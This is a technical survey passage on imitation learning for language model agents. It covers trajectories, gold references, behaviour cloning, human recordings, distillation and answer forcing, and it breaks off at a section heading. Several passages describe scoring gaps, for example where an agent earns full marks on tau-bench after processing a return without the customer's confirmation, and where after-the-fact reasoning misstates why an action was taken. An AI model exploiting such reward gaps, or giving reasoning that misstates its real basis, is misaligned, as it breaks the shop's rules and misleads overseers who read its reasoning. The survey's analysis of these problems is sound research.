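# Gold-standard trajectories and imitation learning for language model agents

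## Trajectories, demonstrations and the place of imitation in training

Imitation learning trains a machine, the student, to do a task using recordings of an expert doing it well. The expert may be a person, a program or another model. Training adjusts the student until it tends to do what the expert did in the same situation. Engineers first used the method for vehicles and robots. Developers adopted it for language models in the 2020s, and it is now an ordinary step in making a language model agent.

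### Agents and trajectories

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and give it a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools (a web browser, a memory, a computer interface) and the code that connects them to the model. The model writes a command, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command.

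What comes back from the world at each step is an *observation*: a web page, a database record, an error message, a customer's answer. What the model produces in response is an *action*, such as a tool call, a click or a message. Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, and Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBank*, a collection of about 51,000 recorded attempts, treat the reasoning and the act that follows it as one action. The full record of an attempt is a *trajectory*. In their notation it is

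(u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ)

where u is the instruction, each a is an action and each o an observation.

The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. For a language model agent, the policy is the model itself, written π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history hₜ, which is everything in the trajectory up to that point. The policy depends on the history because the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) formalizes this in the standard way, as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a true state, each action changes it, and the agent receives only a partial view of the result.

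### A refund request

For example, a customer of an online shop writes that the headphones she bought for $80 do not suit her and that she wants her money back. The shop's agent can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy, issue a refund (to the customer's card or as store credit) and send a reply. The refund policy allows refunds to the card within 30 days of delivery. After that, the shop gives only store credit, and the customer must agree to it first. Here, "refund policy" means the shop's document, while "policy" on its own means the model's rule for choosing actions.

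A good trajectory runs as follows.

1. The agent looks up the order. The record shows headphones at $80, a card payment, and delivery 45 days ago.
2. The agent opens the refund policy and gets back the text with the 30-day limit, the store-credit rule and the need for the customer's agreement.
3. The agent writes to the customer that the period for a card refund has ended, and offers $80 in store credit. She accepts.
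4. The agent issues $80 as store credit, and the tool returns a confirmation.
5. The agent tells the customer that the credit is in her account.

The refund tool would also have accepted the card in step 4, so the shop's rule holds only if the agent follows it. The same is true of some rules in real test environments. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline desk, each with a database, tools to read and change it, a document of rules, and a second language model playing the customer. The tools enforce some of the rules, and the agent has to follow the rest unaided. The paper's sample trajectory is similar to the refund case. A traveller asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline does not allow, and the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

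### Two meanings of "gold"

The refund trajectory is a *demonstration* if somebody records it so that a model can learn to copy it, and a *gold trajectory* if somebody has also checked it and accepted it as a standard to copy.

Researchers also use "gold" for the much smaller reference against which they score an attempt. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) uses "golden" for any annotated correct value, whether a final state of the system or a list of tool calls. In the refund case, the gold state would be a line or two in the database showing $80 of store credit and no refund to the card. Song and colleagues use both senses in one paper, where a weaker agent can learn from "gold interaction trajectories" and a "gold final answer" determines whether an attempt succeeded.

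It matters which one is meant, because an attempt can match the reference and still be a bad example to copy. If the agent skips steps 2 and 3, guesses that store credit is usual, and issues it, the database still ends up correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in τ-bench's scoring, where an agent can earn full marks even if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

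Scoring against a reference can also penalise correct behaviour. An agent that reads the refund policy before it looks up the order has done nothing wrong, but a scorer that requires the reference actions in the reference order would mark it down. In one case from the Korean benchmark, the golden action fills a tank by 20 units, and strict matching penalises an agent that reaches the same state with two fills of 10. Some tasks have no single correct sequence. *AgriGym* (2026), a test of agents that advise farmers, has an expert's reference answer for each consultation but no "unique gold action sequence", so it gives up to four points for agreement with that answer and up to six for how the agent reached its own.

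References can also be wrong. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, even the revised τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a single correct outcome. A match with a gold answer is therefore only some evidence that a trajectory is worth copying, and how much more evidence a developer should want is disputed.

### From a van to a language model

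*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats each decision in the demonstrations as a question with a known answer and trains the student to predict that answer. The classic case is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction of travel. He was still only planning to train it on a human driver, but he already warned that the network would need examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

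Three years later, Pomerleau had carried out the plan. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a version in which a person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes. From each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, the network learned to predict the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. It could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not seen in training.

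As expected, the recording contained no examples of steering back to the centre of the road, because a competent driver stays there. Pomerleau created these examples in software by shifting every image sideways, seven steps to the left and seven to the right, and calculating the steering correction for each shifted image.

For language models the procedure is nearly the same. Training minimises the sum

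−Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

over all steps of all demonstrations, which means that it raises the probability of each expert action given the history that led to it. An action here is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicting the next token is what a language model does anyway, so behaviour cloning required no new machinery. In this field people usually call it *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. The instruction-tuning projects FLAN and T0, both from 2021, applied it to written instructions paired with good responses, in effect trajectories with a single action. Longer trajectories came soon after, for example in OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to browse the web partly from recordings of people doing so.

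Early collections of trajectories were small. Song and colleagues list two from 2023, one with 1,344 trajectories across three tasks and one with 1,866 across six. Their own collection, from a year later, covers 16 tasks. By October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues were training NVIDIA's Nemotron models on more than a million trajectories (*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026).

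### Where copying comes in the order of training

Demonstrations are only one part of an agent's training. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of general text. The resulting *base model* has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions. SFT then trains the model on demonstrations, and preference tuning trains it on judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained on human preferences. Most current developers use several of these sources. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes modern pipelines as combinations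 of demonstrations, preference signals, checkable rewards and feedback from interaction.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on selected material in a "midtraining" stage and on long documents in another, followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. The last three stages took about nine of the roughly 56 days of training.

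The same team also trained a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model. The SFT step is therefore customary but not strictly necessary, at least for mathematics, programming and precise instruction-following, where the team tried skipping it. Even this variant had learned from demonstrations, however, because the midtraining data included instruction data and examples of written-out reasoning.

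Singhal and colleagues blur the boundary further by making agent trajectories a tenth of their midtraining mixture and holding back the best ones for SFT. In one experiment, they trained a model on 100 billion tokens of the mixture and then put it through full SFT. It solved 63.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A model midtrained without the trajectories solved 60.5%, and one with no midtraining solved 59.7%, so most of the benefit of midtraining on that test came from the trajectories.

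By late 2026 the dedicated SFT stage can be quite modest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in November 2026, describes a short SFT phase for the agentic side of the model. The training data were trajectories from an earlier version of the same model, filtered for correctness and quality. This phase was meant to set the format of responses and tool calls and to start off some reasoning habits. RL then ran for four weeks and over 100 million attempts. Developers using a recipe like this rely on imitation to make the student's own attempts worth scoring.

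### What copying offers and what it leaves out

One advantage of imitation is that nobody has to write a reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out that many environments return no usable score. For example, a web form may seem to have gone through, but the agent gets no sign of whether each field was right. Even where a score is possible, specifying it takes care. A reward for the refund task that checks only the database would give full credit to the attempt that never asked the customer. The demonstration includes that question at step 3, whether or not the developer thought of it as a separate requirement.

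Imitation also spares the student from having to find good actions by trial and error. Suppose, for illustration, that an untrained model has a one-in-five chance of choosing acceptably at each of the refund's five steps. It would complete the refund properly about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ = 0.00032), so RL with a single score at the end would have almost nothing to reinforce. One demonstration provides a target at every step. This is a large part of why imitation is usually faster and cheaper than RL, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*.

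The same survey distinguishes how an expert acts from why. Behaviour cloning trains the student to copy how the expert acts, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the expert's goal from the demonstrations and then trains the student to pursue it. Behaviour cloning gives the student no such goal, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that it is not generally meant to produce a student better than its expert. It also rewards the student for copying the expert's bad habits.

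Suppose that every refund demonstration in a training set concerns a late return. "Follow the refund policy" and "offer store credit to anyone who wants money back" then predict the same actions, so the training objective does not favour either. The student's response to a customer who writes on day ten will show which of the two it has learned. The developer should add demonstrations of prompt returns, but a student that has memorised "30 days" will still fail when the shop extends the period to 60. This limit of the objective need not show up in every result, because a language model already knows a good deal about shops and refunds before SFT. It may well settle on the sensible reading even though the demonstrations alone do not make it do so.

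Zhang and colleagues stress that the student never observes the outcomes of its own actions during this kind of training, which leaves it poorly prepared when a mistake leads to a situation the expert never encountered (the problem of covariate shift). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Agentic Critical Training* that the student learns that an action is correct, but not why it is better than the alternatives.

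They tested whether this hurts performance. At each step of the expert's trajectories, they drew an alternative action from the untrained model, showed the model both actions in random order, and used RL to reward it for picking the expert's. They then trained it by ordinary imitation on the same demonstrations. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the extra stage raised success on simulated household tasks from 85.7% to 89.8%, and the average score on simulated science experiments from 21.9 to 32.9 out of 100. Controls with equal amounts of training indicated that the comparison itself produced the gain, so plain copying leaves useful information in the demonstrations unused. However, the method still treats the expert's choice as correct at every step, so a model that learns to prefer store credit this way is no better protected against an expert who was wrong to offer it.

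## Recording people as they do the task

The recordings from Pomerleau's van paired each camera image with the steering direction at that moment, so they were already a list of situations and correct answers. Recording a person at a computer instead produces a video of the screen and a stream of mouse and keyboard signals. Someone then has to decide which signals make up each action and what the person could see when they chose it.

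*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of this work. The project, led from the University of Hong Kong with the company Moonshot AI, trains *computer-use agents*, which look at screenshots and operate a computer by clicking and typing.

### From raw events to actions

The recording program runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It saves the video, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is the text description of buttons and fields that screen readers use. Annotators chose their own tasks from a list of about 200 applications and websites, since they knew some programs much better than others. The project asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. After finishing a task, the annotator reviewed the recording, wrote an instruction describing the goal, and uploaded both.

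A single task can generate thousands of low-level events. Suppose a human support worker at the shop in the refund example types order number 48213 into a search box, scrolls down and clicks a button marked "Store credit". The typing alone produces ten events, a press and a release for each digit, and the mouse sends its position continuously as it moves. OpenCUA's rules merge consecutive key presses into one "write" action and key combinations such as Ctrl+C into a single action. They add up the turns of the scroll wheel into one scroll, treat a mouse movement as preparation for the click or drag that follows, and keep only the movement's start and end. The support worker's activity becomes a write, a scroll and a click, which are among the dozen or so actions the agent can carry out.

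Each action then needs to be paired with an observation. For a click, Wang and colleagues go back to the start of the mouse movement and search backwards from there for the last visually distinct frame. They don't use the frame at the moment of the click because the cursor is already on the "Store credit" button. A student trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the cursor is, which would be right almost every time in training but useless in real use, where nobody moves the cursor into place for it. Clicks make up about 60% of the actions in the data, so a poor choice of frame would have spoiled most of the dataset. After the last action, the program adds a closing frame and a "terminate" action so that the student also has examples of stopping.

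Reviewers then graded every task by hand as rejected, ok, good or excellent, based on how clear the goal was and how varied and complex the work was. The grades mostly reflect how well the task was chosen, and the project did not require every step to be correct. Researchers disagree about whether demonstrations should contain mistakes.

The resulting dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 tasks, with an average of 18.6 steps per task. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. A little over half come from Windows, and the rest are split between macOS and Ubuntu. The largest earlier human collection that the paper lists, recorded on Android phones, has 15,283 tasks and averages 5.5 steps per task.

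### The missing reasons

Wang and colleagues first trained a model directly on about 27,000 trajectories of this kind, each a plain sequence of screenshots and actions. The model solved 4.4% of the tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real operating system, each with a script that checks the result. People complete about 72% of the tasks.

The result was probably poor because the recordings show what people did but not why. The support worker clicked "Store credit" because she had seen the delivery date two screens earlier and knew the 30-day rule. The student gets only a screenshot and the coordinates of her click, and has to infer her reason for clicking there.

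OpenCUA's remedy is to have a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the missing reasoning in three roles:

- A *reflector* compares the screenshots before and after each action. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and training leaves that step out. If the step was right, it describes what changed on the screen.
- A *generator* receives the goal, the earlier actions and reflections, the current screenshot and the action that the person actually took. It writes reasoning that leads up to the action, including any recovery from an earlier mistake. For clicks, it also gets a red marker at the right spot and an enlarged view of the area.
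- A *summariser* rewrites vague instructions to match what the person did, and scores the trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and fit with the goal.

The reflector also checks the generator's text against the screenshot and the recorded action. Each step has three versions: a short statement of the action, the same statement with a thought before it, and a longer one that begins by describing the screen. The training data mix all three.

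With this recipe and about the same number of trajectories, a small model reached 18.5%. The recipe also added other kinds of training data and several screenshots of history, so the whole rise from 4.4% can't be attributed to the reasoning. The ablations, in which the team changed one part at a time, are more informative. On a smaller dataset of 17,000 trajectories, replacing an earlier, shorter style of reasoning with the reflective kind raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%. Training only on the version with a thought, instead of the mixture, lowered success from 18.5% to 13.1%.

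The team also varied how much the finished model wrote before acting. It solved 16.9% of tasks when it stated only the action, 18.5% when it wrote a thought first, and 17.6% when it also described the screen. These differences could easily be chance, since three runs of another OpenCUA model under identical settings ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%.

The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark. In October 2025, this was the best result for an open model. Besides human demonstrations, its training data included 8,000 trajectories generated by other AI systems. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system that combines models with extra software at 90.2%, both well above the human score on the original test.

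Developers now use harder versions of OSWorld. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes 108 long tasks averaging about 27 checkpoints each, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model scored 89.3% on version 2.1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Scores on either version can't be compared with OpenCUA's 45.0%. OpenCUA remains useful mainly because its data and methods are public. The makers of the leading systems disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell how much of their progress came from human recordings.

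### Can reasons written afterwards be trusted?

The model that writes the reasoning is given the action and asked for a train of thought that would lead to it, so the reasoning is a reconstruction. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) used the same approach for its agent, PC Agent-E. The published prompt makes the text read like a first-hand account by telling Claude to "write as if you are thinking in real-time before taking the action" and forbidding any mention of the red marks that show where the person clicked.

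The reason Claude writes for a recorded action is weak evidence of what the person was thinking. One support worker may check the delivery date and apply the 30-day rule, while another offers store credit to everyone out of habit. On a late return, both leave the same recording, and Claude would probably cite the 30-day rule for both. Checking the text against the screen can catch a reason that contradicts the order record, but not a false one that fits it.

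An invented reason may still teach the student something useful. If every demonstration concerns a late return, the student could learn to always offer store credit, but a written thought that cites the 30-day limit steers it towards the refund policy instead. The annotating model bases that thought on its own interpretation of the shop's rules, so the student will learn any mistakes in that interpretation along with the recorded click.

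The effect on the student's behaviour can be stated more exactly. Write zₜ for the reasoning at step t. The annotating model draws it from some distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, aₜ), which depends on the action, whereas the student must produce it from the history alone. Training minimises

−Σ [log π(zₜ | hₜ) + log π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)]

over all steps. Suppose that the student fits this data perfectly. In any given situation it will then write each reason, and take each action after it, as often as they occur together in the data. Adding up over all the reasons, it chooses each action exactly as often as the expert did, whatever q was. So in familiar situations, false reasons need not lead to wrong actions. They matter more in unfamiliar ones, where "the 30 days have passed" and "we always give store credit" point in different directions. They also matter to anyone who reads the agent's reasoning to find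 out why it did something.

The student writes its reasoning before it acts, so the reasoning can influence the action, whereas it could not have influenced the person in the recording. It is unclear how strong this influence is. The OpenCUA model did nearly as well when it skipped the thought, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from training on reasoning, even if the model writes none later. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents whose thoughts sometimes do not match their actions. For example, an agent may write that it needs to type some text and press Enter, but then only press Enter. A better test would be to alter the thought and see whether the action changes with it.

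### Small and large collections compared

PC Agent-E began with far fewer recordings than OpenCUA. Two annotators recorded 312 tasks on their own Windows computers in one day, spending about three minutes on each. They could discard a bad recording or rewrite the task description to match what they had done. The researchers then used rules to filter out faulty steps and otherwise relied on the annotators' competence.

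Claude 3.7 Sonnet first added reasoning to each human step. Then, given the same screen and history but not the person's choice, it proposed nine other ways to continue, each with its own reasoning. Nobody carried out these alternatives. The history always came from the person's recording, so each suggestion started from a point that a competent user had reached. This expanded the 312 trajectories into about 27,000 training examples.

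The test was a revised set of 141 Windows tasks, on which Claude itself solved 32.6%.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| None of the below | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with added reasoning | 17.2% |
| 3,120 complete trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories, with nine alternatives at each step | 36.0% |

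Training on the human recordings alone let the model solve about three more tasks. The recordings were much more useful as realistic situations in which to ask a stronger model what to do. However, the comparison with Claude's complete trajectories is probably too favourable to the method, because the team trained on all ten of Claude's attempts at each task, apparently including the failures. There could be many of these, since Claude solves a third of the test tasks.

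The recordings were short, with more than 90% having 15 steps or fewer, and this also affected the agent's performance. When the team raised the agent's limit from 30 steps to 50, its score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because the agent failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo its own work.

MolmoWeb, from the Allen Institute for AI, collected about 36,000 browser trajectories from human workers and had a person review each one. Workers used a Chrome extension that broke the task into subtasks, and they ticked off each subtask as they completed it. If a subtask was impossible, for example because a shop did not offer the filter named in the instruction, they left a note. Reviewers checked that the task was complete and that the screenshots and actions were in order, and sent failures back for revision or a fresh recording. The team also cut the long recordings at the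 subtask boundaries to make 116,000 short demonstrations of single skills, such as filling in a form.

Recording at this standard changed how people worked. The extension could miss events if workers moved too fast, so they had to wait after every action for the page to load and the screenshot to register, and a warning appeared if they hurried. OpenCUA, by contrast, tried to disturb its annotators' habits as little as possible.

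Despite this care, the student model learned less from the human trajectories than from those generated by a model. Using an earlier version of the data, Gupta and colleagues trained one model on 28,000 human trajectories and another on 106,000 synthetic ones. On WebVoyager, a test on live websites, the first scored 27.8% and the second 67.8%. Adding the human data to the synthetic data raised the score only to 68.5%, and slightly lowered the score on a second test.

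The difference in quantity does not explain this. The team also collected 2,700 trajectories of each kind for the same instructions, and training on the synthetic ones again gave the higher score, 53.0% to 35.4%. The automatic judge that scored WebVoyager had also filtered the synthetic collection, which may have raised the synthetic data's score there, but the synthetic data also did better on two other tests with different judges.

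Gupta and colleagues suggest several causes. People explore when they do not know a website, so their recordings contain detours. They also scroll by irregular amounts, while the synthetic trajectories always scroll by one full screen. The model that produced most of the synthetic trajectories also read the accessibility tree, which lists what every element on the page is for, so it could go straight to the right one.

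Another possible cause is that, in both projects, a model wrote the thoughts for the human steps afterwards, while the model-made steps came with thoughts written before the action. Neither comparison separates the effect of a human expert from the effect of reasoning added later, so it is too early to conclude that people are poor demonstrators. In OpenCUA's experiments, success on OSWorld rose steadily with more human data, from 9.8% with 7,000 trajectories to 18.5% with 27,000, even though most of the added trajectories came from a different operating system.

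### Who makes the recordings, and on what terms

OpenCUA used 634 part-time annotators: 173 students, 294 workers from the crowdworking site Prolific, and 167 people from four annotation companies. The company annotators produced many more recordings per person. One company supplied 5,000 accepted recordings from 30 people, while the 294 Prolific workers together supplied 1,218.

Published prices for this kind of work are rare, but Wang and colleagues give theirs. Collecting about 22,000 tasks took six months and cost about $20,000. That is about 90 cents a task, or roughly $9 an hour at their stated speed of ten tasks an hour. The written reasoning cost another 60 cents a task, bringing the whole dataset to about $32,000. These figures are a poor guide to what an accountant or an engineer would charge to record specialist work, because many of the annotators were students and they recorded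 mostly everyday software.

Some developers now commission recordings and keep most of them private. Moonshot AI paid for or carried out the annotation of OpenCUA's Ubuntu tasks and agreed to release 5,000 of them. The project trained its models on as many as 41,428 trajectories, nearly half of which are not in the public set. The Allen Institute provided tasks and software to Snorkel AI, a data company it brought in to manage the workers and check their recordings.

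Companies can also record their own staff. In April 2026, Meta announced a tool called the Model Capability Initiative, which would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. According to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, the company argued that its models need "real examples of how people actually use" computers and promised to use the data for nothing else. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool.

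By June, Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month, Meta decided to pause the programme indefinitely while it investigated security problems, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*. An internal leak had exposed collected information across the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which described the programme as suspended in September.

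Such a scheme captures real work at little extra cost, but it also records everything else on the screen. A log of a working day doesn't include task instructions or mark where each task ends, so someone still has to find the tasks before the log can be turned into trajectories.

OpenCUA's consent form sets out what the recording program captures and forbids recording private or sensitive information. Under the project's terms, no data leaves the annotator's computer until the annotator has had a chance to review it and chooses to upload it. A member of the team then checks the recording, GPT-4o rates its privacy risk on a four-level scale, and the project rejects any task that contains private information. GPT-4o sometimes wrongly flags a recording, for instance when a password field appears on screen but stays empty, and human reviewers correct these errors.

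Such safeguards affect what a model can learn from the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand the risks and decline to take part are missing from their dataset. For MolmoWeb, the prompts that generated many of the tasks ruled out logins and personal details such as names, addresses and card numbers. The refund task would break that rule at its first step, because the order record belongs to a customer, and the support worker's consent does not cover her. A developer who wants demonstrations of such work has to get the customer's permission, remove her details from every frame, or build an imitation shop with invented customers.

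## Producing demonstrations with models, programs and past attempts

Simulating the shop's orders, customers and refund tool protects real customers' privacy, and it also means the developer no longer needs a support worker. A language model can attempt the refund thousands of times, and a script can check the database after each attempt.

### Keeping a stronger model's successes

In the most common method, a strong model (the teacher) attempts many tasks, and the developer trains a weaker model (the student) to copy the attempts that pass a check. Training on another model's outputs is called *distillation*, and generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass is called *rejection sampling*.

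The method needs a large supply of tasks with checkable results. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made theirs by breaking working software. They introduced bugs into 128 Python projects that came with their own tests, for example by having a language model rewrite a function badly or a script delete a loop. They kept a bug only if it made at least one test fail, and had a model write a report like one a user might file. This produced about 50,000 tasks for $1,360, although that price covered reports for only 10,000 of them.

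Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts fixed the bug. The team kept at most three successes per task, which left 5,016 trajectories. After training on these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 6.8%. Claude solved 58.2% with the same tools. The Qwen model was also more repetitive than Claude. It issued the same kind of command ten or more times in a row in more than a quarter of its attempts, compared with under 4% for Claude.

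Researchers disagree about how well invented bugs substitute for real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a student model learned slightly less from these invented bugs than from SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real ones. Yang and colleagues had earlier found an advantage of about eight points for the invented bugs, but the SWE-Gym model in their comparison used different agent software. The later comparison held more conditions equal, so it deserves more weight. The 2026 project also built its own tasks on real code and raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

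Websites do not come with tests, so somebody has to invent the tasks and decide whether each attempt succeeded. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, divide this work as a human annotation project would, but give every role to Gemini 3 Pro:

- The *task writer* adopts one of 250 invented personas, explores a website, and writes tasks about things that exist there. It adds hints about what a successful result would look like.
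- The *agent* attempts each task on a freshly reset copy of the site. It sees the task but not the hints.
- The *judge* reads the whole attempt along with the hints, and passes or fails it.

On six simulated websites, this yielded 3,000 tasks and 2,322 approved trajectories. A 9-billion-parameter student improved from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena, a set of human-written tasks on the same sites, where the teacher scored 51.2%. The student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on a business platform absent from its training, so some of what it learned transferred beyond the six websites.

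Filtering attempts with the judge greatly reduced the number needed for training. The student scored 37.0% when trained on 715 approved attempts, the same as when trained on 2,999 unfiltered ones. Lù and Reddy have not measured how often the judge approves a failed attempt, and a judge that is the same model as the agent may miss the same errors.

They also found that a newer teacher can be worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded less often than Gemini 3 Pro on four of the six sites. Developers should therefore test possible teachers on their own tasks before choosing one.

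### The tilt towards easy tasks

Keeping only successes changes the mix of tasks. If tasks of difficulty d make up a share p_d of those attempted, and the teacher succeeds on a fraction s_d of them, their share of the training data is

p_d s_d / Σ p_k s_k

where the sum runs over all difficulty levels k. Yang and colleagues measured Claude's success rate on easy, medium and hard software tasks. If Claude attempts 1,000 tasks of each kind once, those rates give the following mix:

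| Difficulty | Tasks attempted | Success rate | Trajectories kept | Share of training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1,000 | 58.6% | 586 | 50% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 41.0% | 410 | 35% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 17.0% | 170 | 15% |

More attempts at each task help only somewhat. If every hard task had the same 17% chance of success, making three attempts at each task and keeping one success would raise the share of hard tasks to about 20%. But the 17% is probably an average that includes some tasks Claude never solves, and more attempts will not add those.

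It is less clear how much harm the tilt toward easier tasks does. Yang and colleagues trained students on four sets of 500 successes, each harder than the last, and the scores showed no trend (12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%). Song and colleagues, who built AgentBank partly to avoid the tilt, compared its online shopping tasks with those in an earlier collection that kept only GPT-4's successes. An untrained model scored 17.8 on the earlier collection's tasks and 15.8 on the official test, so the filtered tasks seem to have been slightly easier. Yet students trained on the two collections scored almost the same on the official test, 62.4 and 62.8.

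The tilt toward easy tasks should matter more when hard tasks require an action that easy tasks rarely do. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found such a case in WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a request. GPT-4 succeeded on about 35% of the training tasks. A student model trained on those successes often chose an unsuitable product from the first page of results instead of clicking through to the next page. GPT-4 did click through to the next page in some of its failed attempts, but then failed for other reasons.

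Adding all the failures to the training data lowered the student's success rate from 46.4% to 37.2%. To find the useful parts instead, Lan and colleagues restored the shop to five evenly spaced points in each GPT-4 attempt and let the student take over from each one. If the student fails from the start but succeeds once GPT-4 has turned to the second page, for example, GPT-4's actions up to that point evidently helped. The student then trains on those actions, followed by its own successful ending. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. The student then trains on a recovery from the later point, if any attempt has found one, and not on the actions that led to that point.

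This raised success to 58.4%, compared with 53.6% for a method that kept only successes and gave the student the same number of practice attempts. Adding attempts by GPT-3.5, a much cheaper model, raised it to 62.0%, though with more practice. The method works only where the developer can return the environment to any earlier state, which is easy in a simulated shop but not on a live website. *WebSTAR* (2025) avoids this requirement by having a model grade each step of a strong agent's attempts and training only on the steps that pass, so the result depends on the grader.

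### Programs with access to the solution

In a simulator, a program can sometimes work out the right actions directly. Lan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and it averaged only 14.4 points out of 100. The training collection they used therefore combined 1,620 trajectories from GPT-4 Turbo with 500 from a "gold agent", a program that follows fixed rules to solve the experiments.

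Song and colleagues wrote a search program to solve two sets of tasks in simulated homes. The program could read the simulator's source code and complete state. Its solutions are about 30 turns long, compared with an average of four across AgentBank. GPT-3.5 then wrote a reason for each action. Gupta and colleagues also wrote a program, which mapped the links on 500 popular websites and followed routes through them. A language model then wrote an instruction that each route would satisfy. This produced 16,000 trajectories very cheaply, but they show only navigation by clicking and scrolling.

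The weakness of such programs is that they may act on information the student will never have. Suppose that a key lies in one of ten closed drawers. A program that reads the simulator's state opens the right drawer every time, while the student sees ten identical drawers. The best it can learn from these demonstrations is an average over the possible hidden states s:

π(a | h) = Σ P(s | h) π_program(a | h, s)

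Here that means opening each drawer one time in ten. Since the program never opens an empty drawer, no demonstration shows what to do after finding one. A person searching for the key would show the student how to search. A program can also do this if the developer restricts it to what the agent has observed so far, but such a program is harder to write.

### Working backwards from the answer

A language model can also produce demonstrations after being shown the correct answer. When GPT-4 failed a task in AgentBank, such as a question about a database, Song and colleagues sometimes used *answer forcing*. They showed GPT-4 its failed attempt and the correct answer, and asked it to solve the task again without repeating the error. They ran the new actions to check whether they worked, and repeated the process for the tasks GPT-4 still failed. This recovers some of the hard tasks that rejection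 sampling discards.

The new path may rely on the answer. If the prompt gives the correct outcome as $80 in store credit, the model can issue the credit without opening the refund policy. The student, which will not have the answer, then learns to issue credit without checking the policy. Running the actions does not expose this problem.

Song and colleagues asked five people to compare 100 answer-forced trajectories with ordinary ones. The raters preferred the forced trajectory in 11 cases and the ordinary one in 16, and had no preference in the other 73. This suggests the forced trajectories looked about as good, but the comparison did not test whether a student could have chosen the same actions without the answer.

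Yang and colleagues measured a related effect in an experiment where they included a failing test in the bug report. Claude solved 390 of 600 tasks, compared with 328 with an ordinary report, but had less need to reproduce the bug itself. A student trained on these successes tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 test problems, compared with 379 for a student trained on attempts with ordinary reports. Their success rates were 7.3% and 7.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the change in behavior.

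Extra information does less damage when only the judge receives it, so Lù and Reddy withheld their hints from the agent. With about 600 trajectories, the student scored 37.8% when the judge had hints and 35.4% when it did not.

### Giving an attempt a new goal

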